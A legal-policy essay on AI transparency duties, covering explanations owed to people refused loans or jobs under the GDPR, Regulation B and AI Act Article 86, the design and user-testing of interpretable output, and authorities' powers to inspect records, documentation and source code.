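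The Court of Justice largely settled the matter on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit too weak. The Court held that the person concerned can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the particular result. Regulation B similarly requires the reasons given to be those actually used in the decision.

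The Court also held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Suppose the bank sent the applicant its logistic regression with all the weights. She could calculate her score, but she would have to work out which facts had led to the refusal. The GDPR gives people the right to contest such decisions, and she can hardly contest one that she does not understand. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. That is a counterfactual, so the warnings about advice that expires apply here too.

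Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. According to *Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025), the Court's answer is that a company can give the disputed information to a court or authority, which then decides how much the person may see. A company cannot refuse simply by invoking secrecy, but it does not have to publish its model.

The GDPR right covers only decisions made solely by automated means, which leaves a large gap. A bank cannot avoid the right by having an officer approve every score without thought. Evans and colleagues note that regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. The Court also held in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. But if the loan officer really does weigh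 the score against other evidence, the right may not apply.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 fills much of that gap. It applies when a deployer makes a decision "on the basis of" the output of a high-risk system, even if a person makes the final choice. Recital 171 refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output, which is narrower, but a recital cannot add a condition that the article lacks.

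A person can ask for an explanation only if the system has a use listed in Annex III, other than critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal effects or affect her to a similar degree, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. A refused borrower or a rejected job applicant could qualify. A patient whose fracture was missed by software in a medical device could not, because that software is high-risk under Annex I. According to Evans and colleagues, the affected person can also be an organisation, whereas the GDPR protects only individuals.

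The deployer must then explain the role of the system in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The role is easier to explain. The bank would have to tell the applicant whether the score decided the application automatically, or whether an officer weighed it with other information and could have overruled it. The grey-band rule in Regulation B depends on the same facts.

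"Main elements" is harder to interpret, and commentators disagree about whether it includes the reasons for the system's output. Schnurr thinks it does not. The text partly supports him, since it mentions the system's role and the elements of the decision but not the logic of the system, although the GDPR already used that phrase. The final text also dropped Parliament's references to parameters and input data. A practical argument for his reading is that the bank must give the explanation but may have bought a system that cannot produce reasons for its output, and Article 13 requires the provider to describe explanatory features only "where applicable".

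Others read the Act more broadly. Nannini describes it as requiring explanations of individual outputs as well as of how systems operate, although he places that duty on providers. Evans and colleagues consider Article 86 very similar to the GDPR right and think an organisation that cannot explain how it reached a decision will breach both laws. In *The Right to Explanation in the AI Act* (2025), Kaminski and Malgieri also discuss how the two rights fit together. Recital 171 favours the broader view, since the explanation it describes should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

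The better answer probably depends on how much the output mattered to the decision. If the bank automatically refuses everyone who scores below 540, the score is the only main element of the decision. An applicant would learn almost nothing from "you scored 512", and the explanation could hardly be "meaningful" unless the bank also told her what lowered her score. But if an officer refused her mainly because her employer had just gone bankrupt, the bank could explain the decision well without explaining what lowered her score.

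Under its third paragraph, Article 86 also applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation. The loan applicant is therefore among the people who need it least, because Article 18 of the consumer credit directive already entitles her to an explanation of the assessment. Article 86 might still cover reasons that an officer added afterwards. It would help a self-employed baker more if she wanted a business loan, since she would not be borrowing as a consumer. It would also do more for people whom employers or universities reject with the help of a high-risk system.

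| Question | Regulation B | GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Directive 2023/2225, Article 18 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes it? | Lender | Whoever controls the use of the data | Lender | Deployer |
| To whom? | Refused applicant | Person subject to an automated decision | Consumer assessed with automated processing | Affected person |
| About what? | Principal reasons | Procedure and principles actually applied | The assessment, with its logic, risks and effect | The system's role and the decision's main elements |
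| When? | Within 30 days, or on request | Normally within a month of a request | On request | Not stated |
| In what form? | Usually written, with about four reasons at most | Concise and intelligible | Clear and comprehensible | Clear and meaningful |
| How is it judged? | Against the factors actually scored or considered | By whether it is accurate and the person can understand it | Not stated | Not stated |

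Enforcement is uncertain too. Evans and colleagues give the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But Article 99(4), which sets that limit, covers only the provisions it lists, and the 2024 text did not list Article 86. The penalty for a bad explanation may therefore depend on national law. The Act gives individuals no right to compensation.

### A model explanation clause

The following clause would keep the scope of Article 86 and its deference to other EU law, but take its test from Regulation B and the Court of Justice:

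1. When a deployer notifies an affected person of a decision covered by Article 86, it shall inform that person of the right to an explanation. It shall provide the explanation in writing and free of charge within 30 days of a request.
2. The explanation shall state what the AI system produced about the person, and whether that output settled the decision or a human being weighed it with other information.
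3. The explanation shall give the principal reasons for the decision, normally no more than four, in order of importance. These shall be the reasons that actually led to the decision. If the output contributed to the decision, they shall include the main reasons for the output.
4. For each reason, the deployer shall state the information it used about the person and how that information counted against them. It shall also name the group or standard with which it compared the person.
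5. A score, a reference to internal standards, a formula or a complete list of inputs is not in itself an explanation.
6. If the deployer suggests a change that would lead to a different result, it shall state the conditions under which the suggestion holds.
7. The provider shall give the deployer the means to comply with this article, and shall record in the technical documentation how the system selects reasons and how the provider tested them.
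8. The authority shall assess whether the reasons match the records of the decision and whether a person without technical training could understand them. If the deployer claims a trade secret, the authority or a court shall decide what the affected person may see.

The bank's letter could then be short: "Our system gave you 512 points, and we require 540. A loan officer checked the result and did not change it. Compared with all our applicants, your biggest loss of points came from using 92% of your card limit, and your second biggest came from missing two payments last year." She could check both facts, and she would know which one to work on.

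Most of the borrowed parts fit. The deadline, the written form and the ban on giving a score as the only reason would carry over to almost any deployer. The grey-band rule fits especially well, because Article 86 also covers decisions that people and systems make together. Naming a comparison would make sense in recruitment, where an employer could compare a rejected candidate with those it shortlisted. It would be less natural in a system that flags cheating in an exam, where the standard is a rule rather than a group of other students, and the clause allows for either.

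The limit of four reasons should stay flexible, because it comes from a comment about credit applicants, and a decision about a university place or a welfare benefit might depend on one fact or six. Meeting the time limit would cost small deployers money, especially if many rejected candidates asked for reasons at once, so paragraph 1 requires an explanation only on request.

Paragraph 3 is the difficult part. Regulation B was developed around scorecards, which have a fixed list of factors. An employer that uses a large language model to rank CVs has no such list, and if it asks the model for reasons, the answer may read well without describing what determined the ranking. The clause would bar the employer from using the model for that decision unless the employer had a reliable way to find the actual reasons. Nannini reports that Selbst and Powles drew the same conclusion from the GDPR,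 and the withdrawn US circular took the same position on credit.

Adopting the Regulation B test would rule out some systems that predict better than their replacements. In medicine that loss of accuracy might be too great, but Article 86 does not cover medical devices under Annex I. It covers decisions such as who gets a loan, a job or a university place, where the person affected can often correct a mistake if she knows what it is. The test is worth adopting for those decisions, provided the legislature accepts that it restricts which models deployers can use as well as what they write in their letters.

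## Interpretation: output that its user can read correctly

A bank could send an applicant an accurate letter of reasons and still have refused her by mistake, because the loan officer misread the score. Suppose the bank requires 540 points and the scoring system is typically wrong by 40 points either way, as the software company states on page 31 of the instructions. The officer sees 512 in red on the screen and treats it as a clear refusal, although the applicant may well belong above 540. The company has disclosed the error, and the bank can explain what lowered the score, but the officer still relied on a misleading screen.

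### What the officer must be able to do

Article 13(1) of the AI Act requires a design that lets deployers interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. Article 14 goes further for the people who oversee the system. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to interpret the output "correctly", a word that Article 13(1) lacks. This implies that there is a right way to read a score of 512, and that someone could check whether loan officers read it that way.

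A user can read an output correctly even when the output is wrong. Suppose the applicant is a reliable borrower whom the system has underrated. An officer who takes 512 to mean "probably below the line, but uncertain, and less dependable for the self-employed" has read the score correctly, and she has a good chance of catching the mistake. Article 14(4) also covers catching it, since overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output) and to disregard or reverse the output when necessary.

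The duty is flexible. It applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14(3) lets the provider either build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The company might therefore leave the red number on the screen and tell the bank to train its staff, but it can't be sure how much training they will get. Article 26(2) requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, but the general duty to promote AI literacy became weaker in 2026. Article 4, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires providers and deployers to support their staff's AI literacy but not to guarantee any particular level of it.

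The Act prescribes a check for one use, remote biometric identification. Article 14(5) normally forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule is easy to enforce, but both people can make the same mistake if they see the same misleading screen.

### Software that a doctor can check

US law describes more concretely what a professional should be able to do with a system's output. In December 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device, in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To qualify, the software must, among other conditions, be intended to enable a health professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them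 when deciding about a patient. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify, so a program that marks fractures on X-rays would remain a device however clearly it presented its output.

Suppose instead that a program recommends a lower dose of an antibiotic. If the screen shows the patient's weight, the latest kidney test and the guideline that connects them to the dose, the doctor can check the recommendation in a minute or so. The doctor also needs to know if the kidney test is missing or six weeks old. An analysis in the National Law Review describes a similar approach at the FDA, under which the software should present relevant patient information and other knowns and unknowns so that the professional can apply her own judgement.

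The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026. The law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), describes some helpful clarifications but no fundamental move towards deregulation. According to another analysis in the National Law Review, when the FDA judges whether a professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendation, it will consider how time-critical the decision is and how much of it the software automates. This is sensible, because a nurse with 90 seconds to respond to an alarm cannot review much. A loan officer who must clear 60 applications in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, and may have time to read a score but not to question it.

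The US provision would need changes before it could be used in the AI Act. It classifies products and does not impose a duty, so a program that fails the test is still legal if it meets the rules for devices. As FDA quotes the statute, the condition also depends on what the software is "intended" to enable. A manufacturer could sincerely intend doctors to check its recommendations but build a screen that nobody has time to read. An interpretation duty should require evidence that users can check the recommendations.

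It would also suit some professions better than others. A doctor who doubts a recommendation can examine the patient again. A loan officer can check payslips and ask about a missed payment, but she cannot observe whether the applicant will repay. For her, reviewing the basis of a score would have to mean checking the score's limits and the facts behind it, and perhaps reaching a view without the score.

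### Testing with real users

Annex I of the EU device regulation obliges manufacturers to reduce the risk of use errors as far as possible, taking account of users' knowledge, training and working environment. Manufacturers must first make the design safe, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then turn to warnings and training. A device manufacturer therefore could not keep a misleading red number and warn about it on page 31 if it could reasonably fix the screen. Article 9(5) of the AI Act sets a similar order for the risks of high-risk systems: design as far as technically feasible, then control measures, then information and, where appropriate, training. The software company should therefore also consider fixing the screen before it relies on the manual.

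Manufacturers commonly use IEC 62366-1, the international standard on usability engineering for medical devices. Under the standard, a use error is roughly something the user does or fails to do that leads to a result the manufacturer did not intend or the user did not expect. The manufacturer first describes the users, their surroundings and their tasks, and works out which mistakes could cause harm. It then tests early versions of the interface with users and fixes the problems. Finally, it evaluates the finished interface, concentrating on situations where a mistake would be dangerous.

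In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the FDA recommended at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users for this last test. If radiologists and emergency doctors would both use the fracture software, the manufacturer would test at least 15 of each. Participants should resemble the real users, work with the final design under realistic conditions and receive no more training than real users would. Afterwards the testers ask them about any mistakes, since these may come from a confusing label, a poor habit or a misunderstanding of the test.

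Fifteen people are enough to reveal most common problems. If one user in five would misread a display, the probability that at least one of 15 participants does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%. For a mistake that one user in 20 would make, the probability is only 54%. If all 15 participants read the display correctly, the true error rate could still be as high as 18%, at the 95% confidence level. The test is therefore a good way to find faults in a design, but a result with no errors is weak evidence that misreadings are rare. The FDA expects manufacturers to analyse the remaining errors and consider whether a better design would prevent them, but it has not set a pass mark.

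### Machines that communicate their next move

The EU's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. Its ergonomics section covers machines that have self-evolving behaviour and operate with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt such a machine to communicate its planned actions to operators comprehensibly, including "what it is going to do and why".

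When a warehouse robot is about to reverse because a pallet is blocking the aisle, it could shine a light on the floor behind it and display the words "Reversing: aisle blocked". A worker would then know where not to stand and whether moving the pallet would help. She would not need to know anything about the neural network that detected the pallet. The message is useful because it is short and she can read it before the robot moves. A complete account of the robot's calculations would come too late to keep her safe.

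When the EU moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct regime in 2026, it also required the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery law. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Articles 13 and 14, and apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission will therefore have to express "sufficiently transparent" in terms that make sense for a robot or a press, and it could write a clearer duty than the one in Article 13.

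| Rule | Who reads the output | What that person must be able to do | How an authority judges compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US clinical software exclusion | Health professional | Review the basis of a recommendation and avoid relying mainly on the software | By the software's intended purpose, including its design and labelling |
| EU device rules, with IEC 62366-1 | Intended user | Use the device without harmful mistakes | By the risk analysis and tests with users |
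| EU machinery rule | Operator | Understand what the machine will do and why | By whether the communication is comprehensible, with no set test |
| AI Act, Articles 13(1) and 14(4)(c) | Deployer and overseers | Interpret the output correctly and use it appropriately | Not stated |

All four rules describe something a person can do, and none requires a particular kind of model. A neural network with a well-designed screen could therefore comply where a three-line formula with a confusing screen fails. Defining interpretability as a property of the model would shift the focus away from what a person can do, as would using the 2024 device regulators' definition of explainability, which concerns how well someone can explain a device's logic. Article 13(1) of the AI Act already has the right kind of aim, but the Act lacks the device rules' way of checking whether a provider has achieved it.

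### Whether a readable model helps people

The best-known experiments suggest that simple, open models do not reliably lead people to read the output well, so it matters whether the model or its users are tested. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat, and participants saw either its weights as well as its prediction or the prediction alone. The models gave practically the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

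In the first experiment, each of the 1,250 participants guessed what the model would predict for a flat, then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate. People who saw the weights of the two-fact model guessed its predictions best, so by that measure it was the most interpretable. But they did not follow its good predictions more closely than other participants did.

Participants who could see the model's weights were also worse at noticing its bad predictions. When the model greatly overpriced an odd flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, they corrected the mistake less than participants who saw only the prediction. The researchers suspected that the weights overloaded people with information, so they paid less attention to the strange flat. When the researchers pointed out unusual features in a later experiment, this disadvantage largely disappeared. A loan officer might similarly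 gain more from a note such as "few past applicants resemble this one" than from a list of weights.

The participants were members of the public recruited online, and they had little at stake if they guessed wrong about a flat. A study of hospital clinicians gives little reason to expect professionals to do much better. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without help, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. A good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with highlighting. The highlighting should have shown clinicians that the biased model was relying on irrelevant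 features, but any protection it gave was too small to distinguish from chance.

Explanations can also change how much people rely on a system without helping them judge when to rely on it. *Comparison of SHAP and Clinician Friendly Explanations Reveals Effects on Clinical Decision Behaviour* (Hur et al., 2025) measured how far 63 doctors moved towards a system's advice, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). The average was 0.50 when the doctors saw only the result, 0.61 when they also saw a SHAP chart, and 0.73 when they saw the chart and a clinical explanation. This scale measures acceptance, which is desirable only if the advice is right. The increase therefore does not prove that doctors understood the advice better, though a company could present it that way.

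*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who worked in human resources or, like the officer in the loan example, in banking. They were as likely to follow recommendations from a discriminatory system as from one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The experiment did not compare simple models with complex ones, but it suggests that some faults are almost impossible to see one case at a time. For example, a loan officer who reads every score correctly may never notice that the system marks women down by an average of 15 points.

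Schnurr reports a study in which people found the output of some supposedly interpretable models harder to anticipate than that of black-box models. Other studies Schnurr cites found that people are more likely to follow explanations that confirm what they already believe, and that an explanation of one case can influence their decisions in later cases. A misleading explanation could therefore do harm long after the officer has decided the case it explains.

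These results show that a provider cannot rely on the type of model or the presence of an explanation tool to establish that users will read its system's output correctly. Explanations may still be useful, since the good model in the hospital study helped slightly more with them than without.

### When an explanation tool misleads its reader

An explanation that doesn't mean what it appears to mean can mislead even a careful reader. The loan applicant who saved towards a target balance assumed that exceeding the target could not hurt her chances and that the advice would still hold as her age and income changed. Günther and colleagues call these assumptions monotonicity and stability.

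A third assumption, stability around the input, is more of a risk for the loan officer. An officer who sees that one applicant needed another $10,000 in her account may conclude that similar applicants need about the same. With a complex model, someone slightly different might need $2,000 or be unable to qualify by saving at all. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability gives no reliable information about how the model behaves. A counterfactual with either kind is informative, though perhaps only within a range too narrow to be useful. The applicant cannot tell from the advice alone which of these cases applies to her.

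Their second example is a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. For a 43-year-old patient, the SHAP value for age is −0.22, so her age lowers the predicted risk. For a 53-year-old patient it is zero. The doctor might infer that the first patient's predicted risk would rise if she were ten years older, but that does not follow. A patient's SHAP values and the average prediction add up to the model's prediction for her:

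prediction = average prediction + SHAP value for age + SHAP value for angina + …

A chart of the age values shows only one term in this sum, and the other terms can change with age too. Suppose ten more years raise the age term by 0.22 but lower the angina term by 0.30. The predicted risk would fall by 0.08, although the age chart slopes upwards. Günther and colleagues show a case of such a reversal.

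The doctor can take the chart at face value if the model is additive, as a points-based scorecard is, but few complex models are. It may be enough for the model to be nearly additive for patients like the one in question. Günther and colleagues test this by looking at patients who share the same value for one fact, such as age, and measuring how much the SHAP value for that fact still varies among them. If the average variance is at most ε for each of d facts, an additive model can reproduce the original in that region with

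mean squared error ≤ d² × ε

For a credit score based on five facts, a typical variation of 2 points gives ε = 4. The mean squared error is then at most 25 × 4 = 100, so the typical error is at most 10 points. That would be tolerable for an applicant 28 points short of the line. With 50 facts, the same variation would guarantee only a typical error of at most 100 points. The real error might be much smaller, but the officer could not count on it.

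An explanation card for SHAP shows this by adding two dotted lines to the chart, which mark the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when age changes and everything else stays the same. The doctor can use the chart to predict what a change in age would do only if the lines are close together. Günther and colleagues suggest that such cards could help providers comply with Article 13, and the cards' content is less misleading than a SHAP chart alone. But the cards have not been tested on users, and the flat-price experiments are a reason for caution. The extra lines and a paragraph of caveats might prevent a mistake, or might distract the officer from an obvious error in the file.

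### General information or a simpler model

Schnurr would not normally require any of these tools, because he thinks general information about a system usually helps people infer why it produced a certain result. He would require extra methods only where general information was not enough to control a serious risk. Explanation tools can be unfaithful to the model, unstable or resource-intensive, and there is no accepted measure of interpretability for setting a threshold. Human decisions can also be opaque, although the law has established ways of holding people responsible for them.

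He also suggests that showing the uncertainty of a particular output may sometimes work better than explaining it. If the loan officer's screen showed "512, probably between 472 and 552", the officer could see that the applicant might belong on either side of 540 without needing a description of the model. The range would have to be reliable for applicants like her, which is harder to achieve than a general statement of accuracy.

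Schnurr's reading is convenient for providers. The think tank that published it lists Amazon and Microsoft among the project's supporters, alongside Belgian and Greek regulators, and says the supporters bear no responsibility for the content. The argument is reasonable as an account of what information may achieve, but weaker as an account of what Article 13(1) requires. General information makes it possible for users to interpret output correctly, but the article requires a design that enables them to do so, and whether a manual has that effect on a busy officer is a question of fact.

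Other researchers would restrict the choice of model. Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that a separate explanation cannot be completely faithful to a black box, because a completely faithful one would make the black box unnecessary. Rudin also disputes that simpler models have to be less accurate. For example, a short list of rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to assess defendants. Schnurr accepts that interpretable models can do relatively well on data in tables, such as credit records, but sees a much larger gap between them and black boxes for text, images and video.

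Bordt and colleagues base their case on incentives. When a bank has to justify a refusal to someone who may sue, it can pick the most convenient of many technically defensible explanations. They conclude that a legislature unwilling to allow that much discretion would have to forbid black boxes in such cases. They are less worried about cooperative settings, such as a company developing a diagnostic tool with doctors, where everyone wants to find the mistakes. The relationship in Article 13 lies between the two. The software company and the bank both want accurate scores, but the company also wants to keep its customer and may prefer an explanation that makes the system look dependable.

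The argument for interpretable models is therefore stronger for explanations to affected persons and for outside scrutiny than for an interpretation duty. The evidence does not show that people who can see inside a model use its output better. A general ban on black boxes under Article 13 could make scores less accurate without changing the misleading red number the officer sees. A simpler model makes more sense as a remedy when a provider has tried other designs and users still misread the output.

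### A model interpretation clause

The clause below keeps the aim of Articles 13(1) and 14(4)(c) and adds a test based on device law:

1. The provider shall design a high-risk AI system so that its intended users, in their normal working conditions, can:
   - state correctly what an output means and how uncertain it is;
   - recognise cases in which the output is unreliable;
   - decide appropriately whether to use the output, seek more information or disregard it.
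2. Before placing the system on the market, the provider shall test whether they can do so. Participants shall represent each group of intended users, and shall work with the final interface, realistic time limits and no more training than deployers will normally provide.
3. The test shall include incorrect outputs and cases from groups for which the system performs less well. The provider shall not tell participants which outputs are incorrect.
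4. Before the test, the provider shall identify the misreadings that could seriously harm an affected person and set a maximum rate for each. The Commission may set maximum rates for particular uses. The number of participants shall be large enough to show whether the system meets them.
5. If the system offers explanations, the provider shall test users with and without them. It shall change or remove an explanation that makes users worse at detecting incorrect outputs.
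6. The provider shall not rely on warnings or training to prevent a misreading that it could reasonably prevent by changing the design.
7. The provider shall repeat the relevant parts of the test after any change that could affect how users read the output. A deployer that replaces the interface shall test its own.
8. The provider shall keep the test plan and results in the technical documentation. The authority shall assess whether the test was realistic and the results acceptable, and may have it repeated.

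For the credit-scoring system, the provider could give loan officers 20 files and ask them what each score means and what they would do next. Some files would contain obvious mistakes, such as an income missing its last zero. If many officers treated a score of 512 as a clear refusal, the provider would have to change the screen, perhaps by adding the range, and test it again. Paragraph 7 matters because many banks would feed the score into their own software, and the provider cannot test those screens without seeing them.

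The main expense is paying enough participants. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of officers make a particular mistake, the company would need 59 participants even if none of them made it, and more if any did. If 60 officers each spent three hours on the test at €50 an hour, their time would cost €9,000, on top of the cost of designing and running it. A supplier to large banks could afford this, but it would be a burden for a start-up, and radiologists' time would cost far more. Allowing a higher maximum rate for less serious misreadings would reduce the cost, as would letting small providers share test cases.

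*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a trade-off between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments with real overseers, which take far more resources and have to suit many different settings. The clause requires experiments anyway because a checklist could confirm that the screen shows a range without revealing that nobody looks at it.

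A test also cannot measure everything that matters. Participants who know they are being watched will probably be more careful than an officer doing routine work months later, so automation bias may be worse in practice than in the results. In recruitment, as Schnurr notes, there may be no agreed answer to which candidate was the right choice. The provider could still test whether recruiters understood a ranking and noticed false information in it, but not whether they hired the best person. Even a loan officer with a perfect score would see only one applicant at a time, so she could not be expected to discover that the system treats a group unfairly.

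## Inspection: records, documentation and source code for authorities

A supervisor could find a pattern that a loan officer misses. Suppose she suspects that a credit-scoring system scores women too low, and she obtains its scores for several thousand past borrowers, along with records of who repaid. If women who scored between 540 and 560 defaulted less often than men in the same band, the system probably underrated the women, regardless of what the software company wrote in its instructions for use.

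An inspector needs a large enough sample of records to tell whether a difference in default rates is likely to be due to chance. If 4% of 2,000 women and 6% of 2,000 men defaulted, the gap would be nearly three times its standard error, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. With only 200 of each, the same gap would be smaller than its standard error and could easily be due to chance. A company that could choose which records to provide might send only the smaller sample.

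An inspection duty takes that choice away from the company. Under the other three duties, the bank and the applicant depend on what somebody tells or shows them. An inspector can examine the system and its records directly, and use them to check whether the other duties were met. For example, if the bank told an applicant that it refused her because of missed payments, the log should contain those missed payments.

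### Explanations written by the regulated firm

Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, argue that explanations supplied by the regulated firm have displaced transparency in its older sense of letting people see for themselves. They contrast a logic of disclosure, in which outsiders get the documents or data themselves, with a logic of communication, in which the holder of the information describes it to them. Disclosure in this sense is closer to an inspection duty than to a duty to supply a manual, although they also want the public to have some of this access.

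Busuioc and her co-authors give the European Central Bank as an example from outside AI. Under pressure to be more open, the bank argued in its annual reports that transparency also meant structuring information so that the public could understand it. They regard this argument as a way for the bank to keep control over what it released.

They see the same change in the debate about AI, where it is easier to justify. Few people could understand a neural network by looking inside it, and an explanation tool seems to offer that understanding. But the firm that supplies the explanation has usually built the model too and, as Bordt and colleagues also warned, can choose the explanation that suits it. It can even build a tool that hides bias from an auditor. Without access to the model or its data, nobody outside the firm can tell whether the explanation is fair.

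The Dutch childcare benefits scandal lends the argument some support. Tax authorities used a learning algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background, and wrongly accused families went bankrupt and lost children to foster care. Officials told people who challenged the system that they could not access its inputs, and reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so". Busuioc and colleagues also cite the Netherlands Court of Auditors, which found that ministries knew little about algorithms they had outsourced. A minister asked about their quality would refer the auditors to the supplier.

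The article discusses the 2021 proposal for the AI Act, so parts of it are out of date. For example, it criticises the lack of a way for individuals to complain to the authorities, which Article 85 of the final Act provides. Its central point still holds, and it applies to some inspection material too, because a technical file is also an account written by the provider. An inspector who reads only the file is still relying on the provider's word. The article treats access to source code and training data as the only power in the proposal that is potentially unmediated.

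### Secrecy, gaming and capacity

Companies object that openness would reveal their trade secrets. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training text on data protection and AI, gives the example of a pricing model. A competitor that copied it would benefit from the technical work at a fraction of the cost, and might also learn the company's commercial strategy. This is a good reason not to publish the model, but a weak reason to withhold it from a supervisor who must keep it confidential. The Court of Justice took a similar approach to explanations for individuals in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

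However, confidentiality limits outside scrutiny. Busuioc and her co-authors want journalists, researchers and campaign groups to act as "fire alarms" that alert authorities to problems, which they cannot do with material that only the authority may see. A reasonable compromise would be to publish test results but leave source code and personal data with the authority.

Some writers also fear that people would game a system if they knew how it worked. Joshua Kroll and co-authors, whom the article quotes, mention tax cheats and terrorists. Rudin replies that gaming a well-designed system does no harm, since a borrower who clears an overdraft to raise her score also becomes a better risk. This argument holds for credit but not for software that detects cheating in exams, because a student who learns the detection rule can avoid it without becoming honest. Confidential inspection largely avoids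 the problem in both cases, because the objection is to publication.

Kroll and his co-authors also argue that source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for checking a system. The supervisor's test of the scores supports them, since she needed data but no code. Code matters more when a product may behave differently under examination. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software detected the test and reduced emissions while it ran, so they would have passed more tests of the same kind too.

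The most serious objection is that the authorities will be short of money and expertise, as Busuioc and colleagues expect. An authority that cannot analyse a data set will fall back on the provider's summary of it. Financial supervisors should cope better than most, because they already review the models that banks use to calculate capital, but a labour or education authority may have nobody who has ever examined a model. More detailed rules can't solve this problem, but they can specify what an authority with few analysts should request first.

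### What other laws let an inspector see

EU medical device law requires manufacturers to draw up technical documentation that is clear, organised and easy to search. For software, it must include evidence of validation, typically including results from the manufacturer's own tests and from a simulated or real working environment. The manufacturer must keep the documentation for at least ten years after the last device goes on the market, or fifteen for implants.

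Authorities can then examine more than the file. Article 93, in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, lets them demand documents and, where justified, free samples of a device or access to it. They also inspect premises, without notice if necessary, and can visit suppliers and subcontractors. An inspector with access to a program that marks fractures could run it on X-rays she chose herself.

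Under section 704 of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, FDA inspectors may enter a device factory at reasonable times after presenting their credentials and a written notice. They may examine equipment and products, and copy the records that the manufacturer must keep. The Act excludes some material from inspection, including prices and most financial and personnel data. A manufacturer that refuses entry commits an offence and cannot legally sell devices from that factory, because the law treats them as adulterated.

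Until February 2026, FDA inspectors did not routinely see a manufacturer's internal audit reports. This exemption was meant to keep the audits candid, but new quality rules ended it. Inspectors can now find out which problems a company already knew about, though its auditors may write more guardedly.

The European Union's machinery law requires manufacturers to include the source code or programming logic in the technical documentation where relevant, and to keep that documentation for at least ten years. A national authority can obtain the code with a reasoned request if it needs the code to check compliance with the safety requirements. The reference to programming logic suits conventional controls, where an inspector can follow a rule such as "stop the press if the guard is open", better than it suits a neural network. For some machines, an annex also requires manufacturers to keep records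 of the safety software versions installed after sale for five years, and records of safety-related decisions by software for one year.

US securities law defines how accurate and detailed a company's records must be. Since 1977, companies with registered securities have had to keep books that reflect their transactions accurately and fairly "in reasonable detail". In 1988 Congress defined this as the level of detail that "would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs". A company that enters a $5,000 bribe as a consulting fee breaks the rule even if the sum is too small to matter to investors. Only knowing violations are crimes, but the SEC can bring civil cases over careless ones. The duty does not come with routine inspections, so the SEC normally gets the books by opening an investigation.

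The closest precedent for AI is algorithmic trading, where software makes decisions faster than anyone can follow. Under Directive 2014/65/EU (MiFID II), a supervisor can ask a trading firm to describe its strategies, limits, controls and tests. The firm must keep records that let the supervisor monitor compliance. High-frequency traders must also store every order, cancellation and quotation in time order. Detailed rules under the directive require them to keep these records for five years and to synchronise their clocks to within 100 microseconds. Firms must also record each material change to their trading software, including who made it and who approved it. After a sudden fall in prices, a supervisor can reconstruct events order by order without first understanding why each algorithm acted as it did.

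### From complaint to source code in the AI Act

The AI Act combines most of these methods. Suppose a women's organisation complains in 2029 about a scoring system that went on the market in 2028. Because banks use the system to provide financial services, the national financial supervisor would normally handle the case under Article 74(6).

An inspector would start with the technical documentation. Article 11 requires the provider to draw it up before the system goes on the market, keep it up to date, and make it clear and comprehensive enough for an authority to assess compliance. The minimum contents in Annex IV include the system's purpose and versions, its main design choices and assumptions, what it optimises for, where its training data came from, and how the provider tested it. The annex also requires test logs and reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". A provider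 that didn't make these records at the time would have to forge them, whereas it could write a persuasive description of its testing years later.

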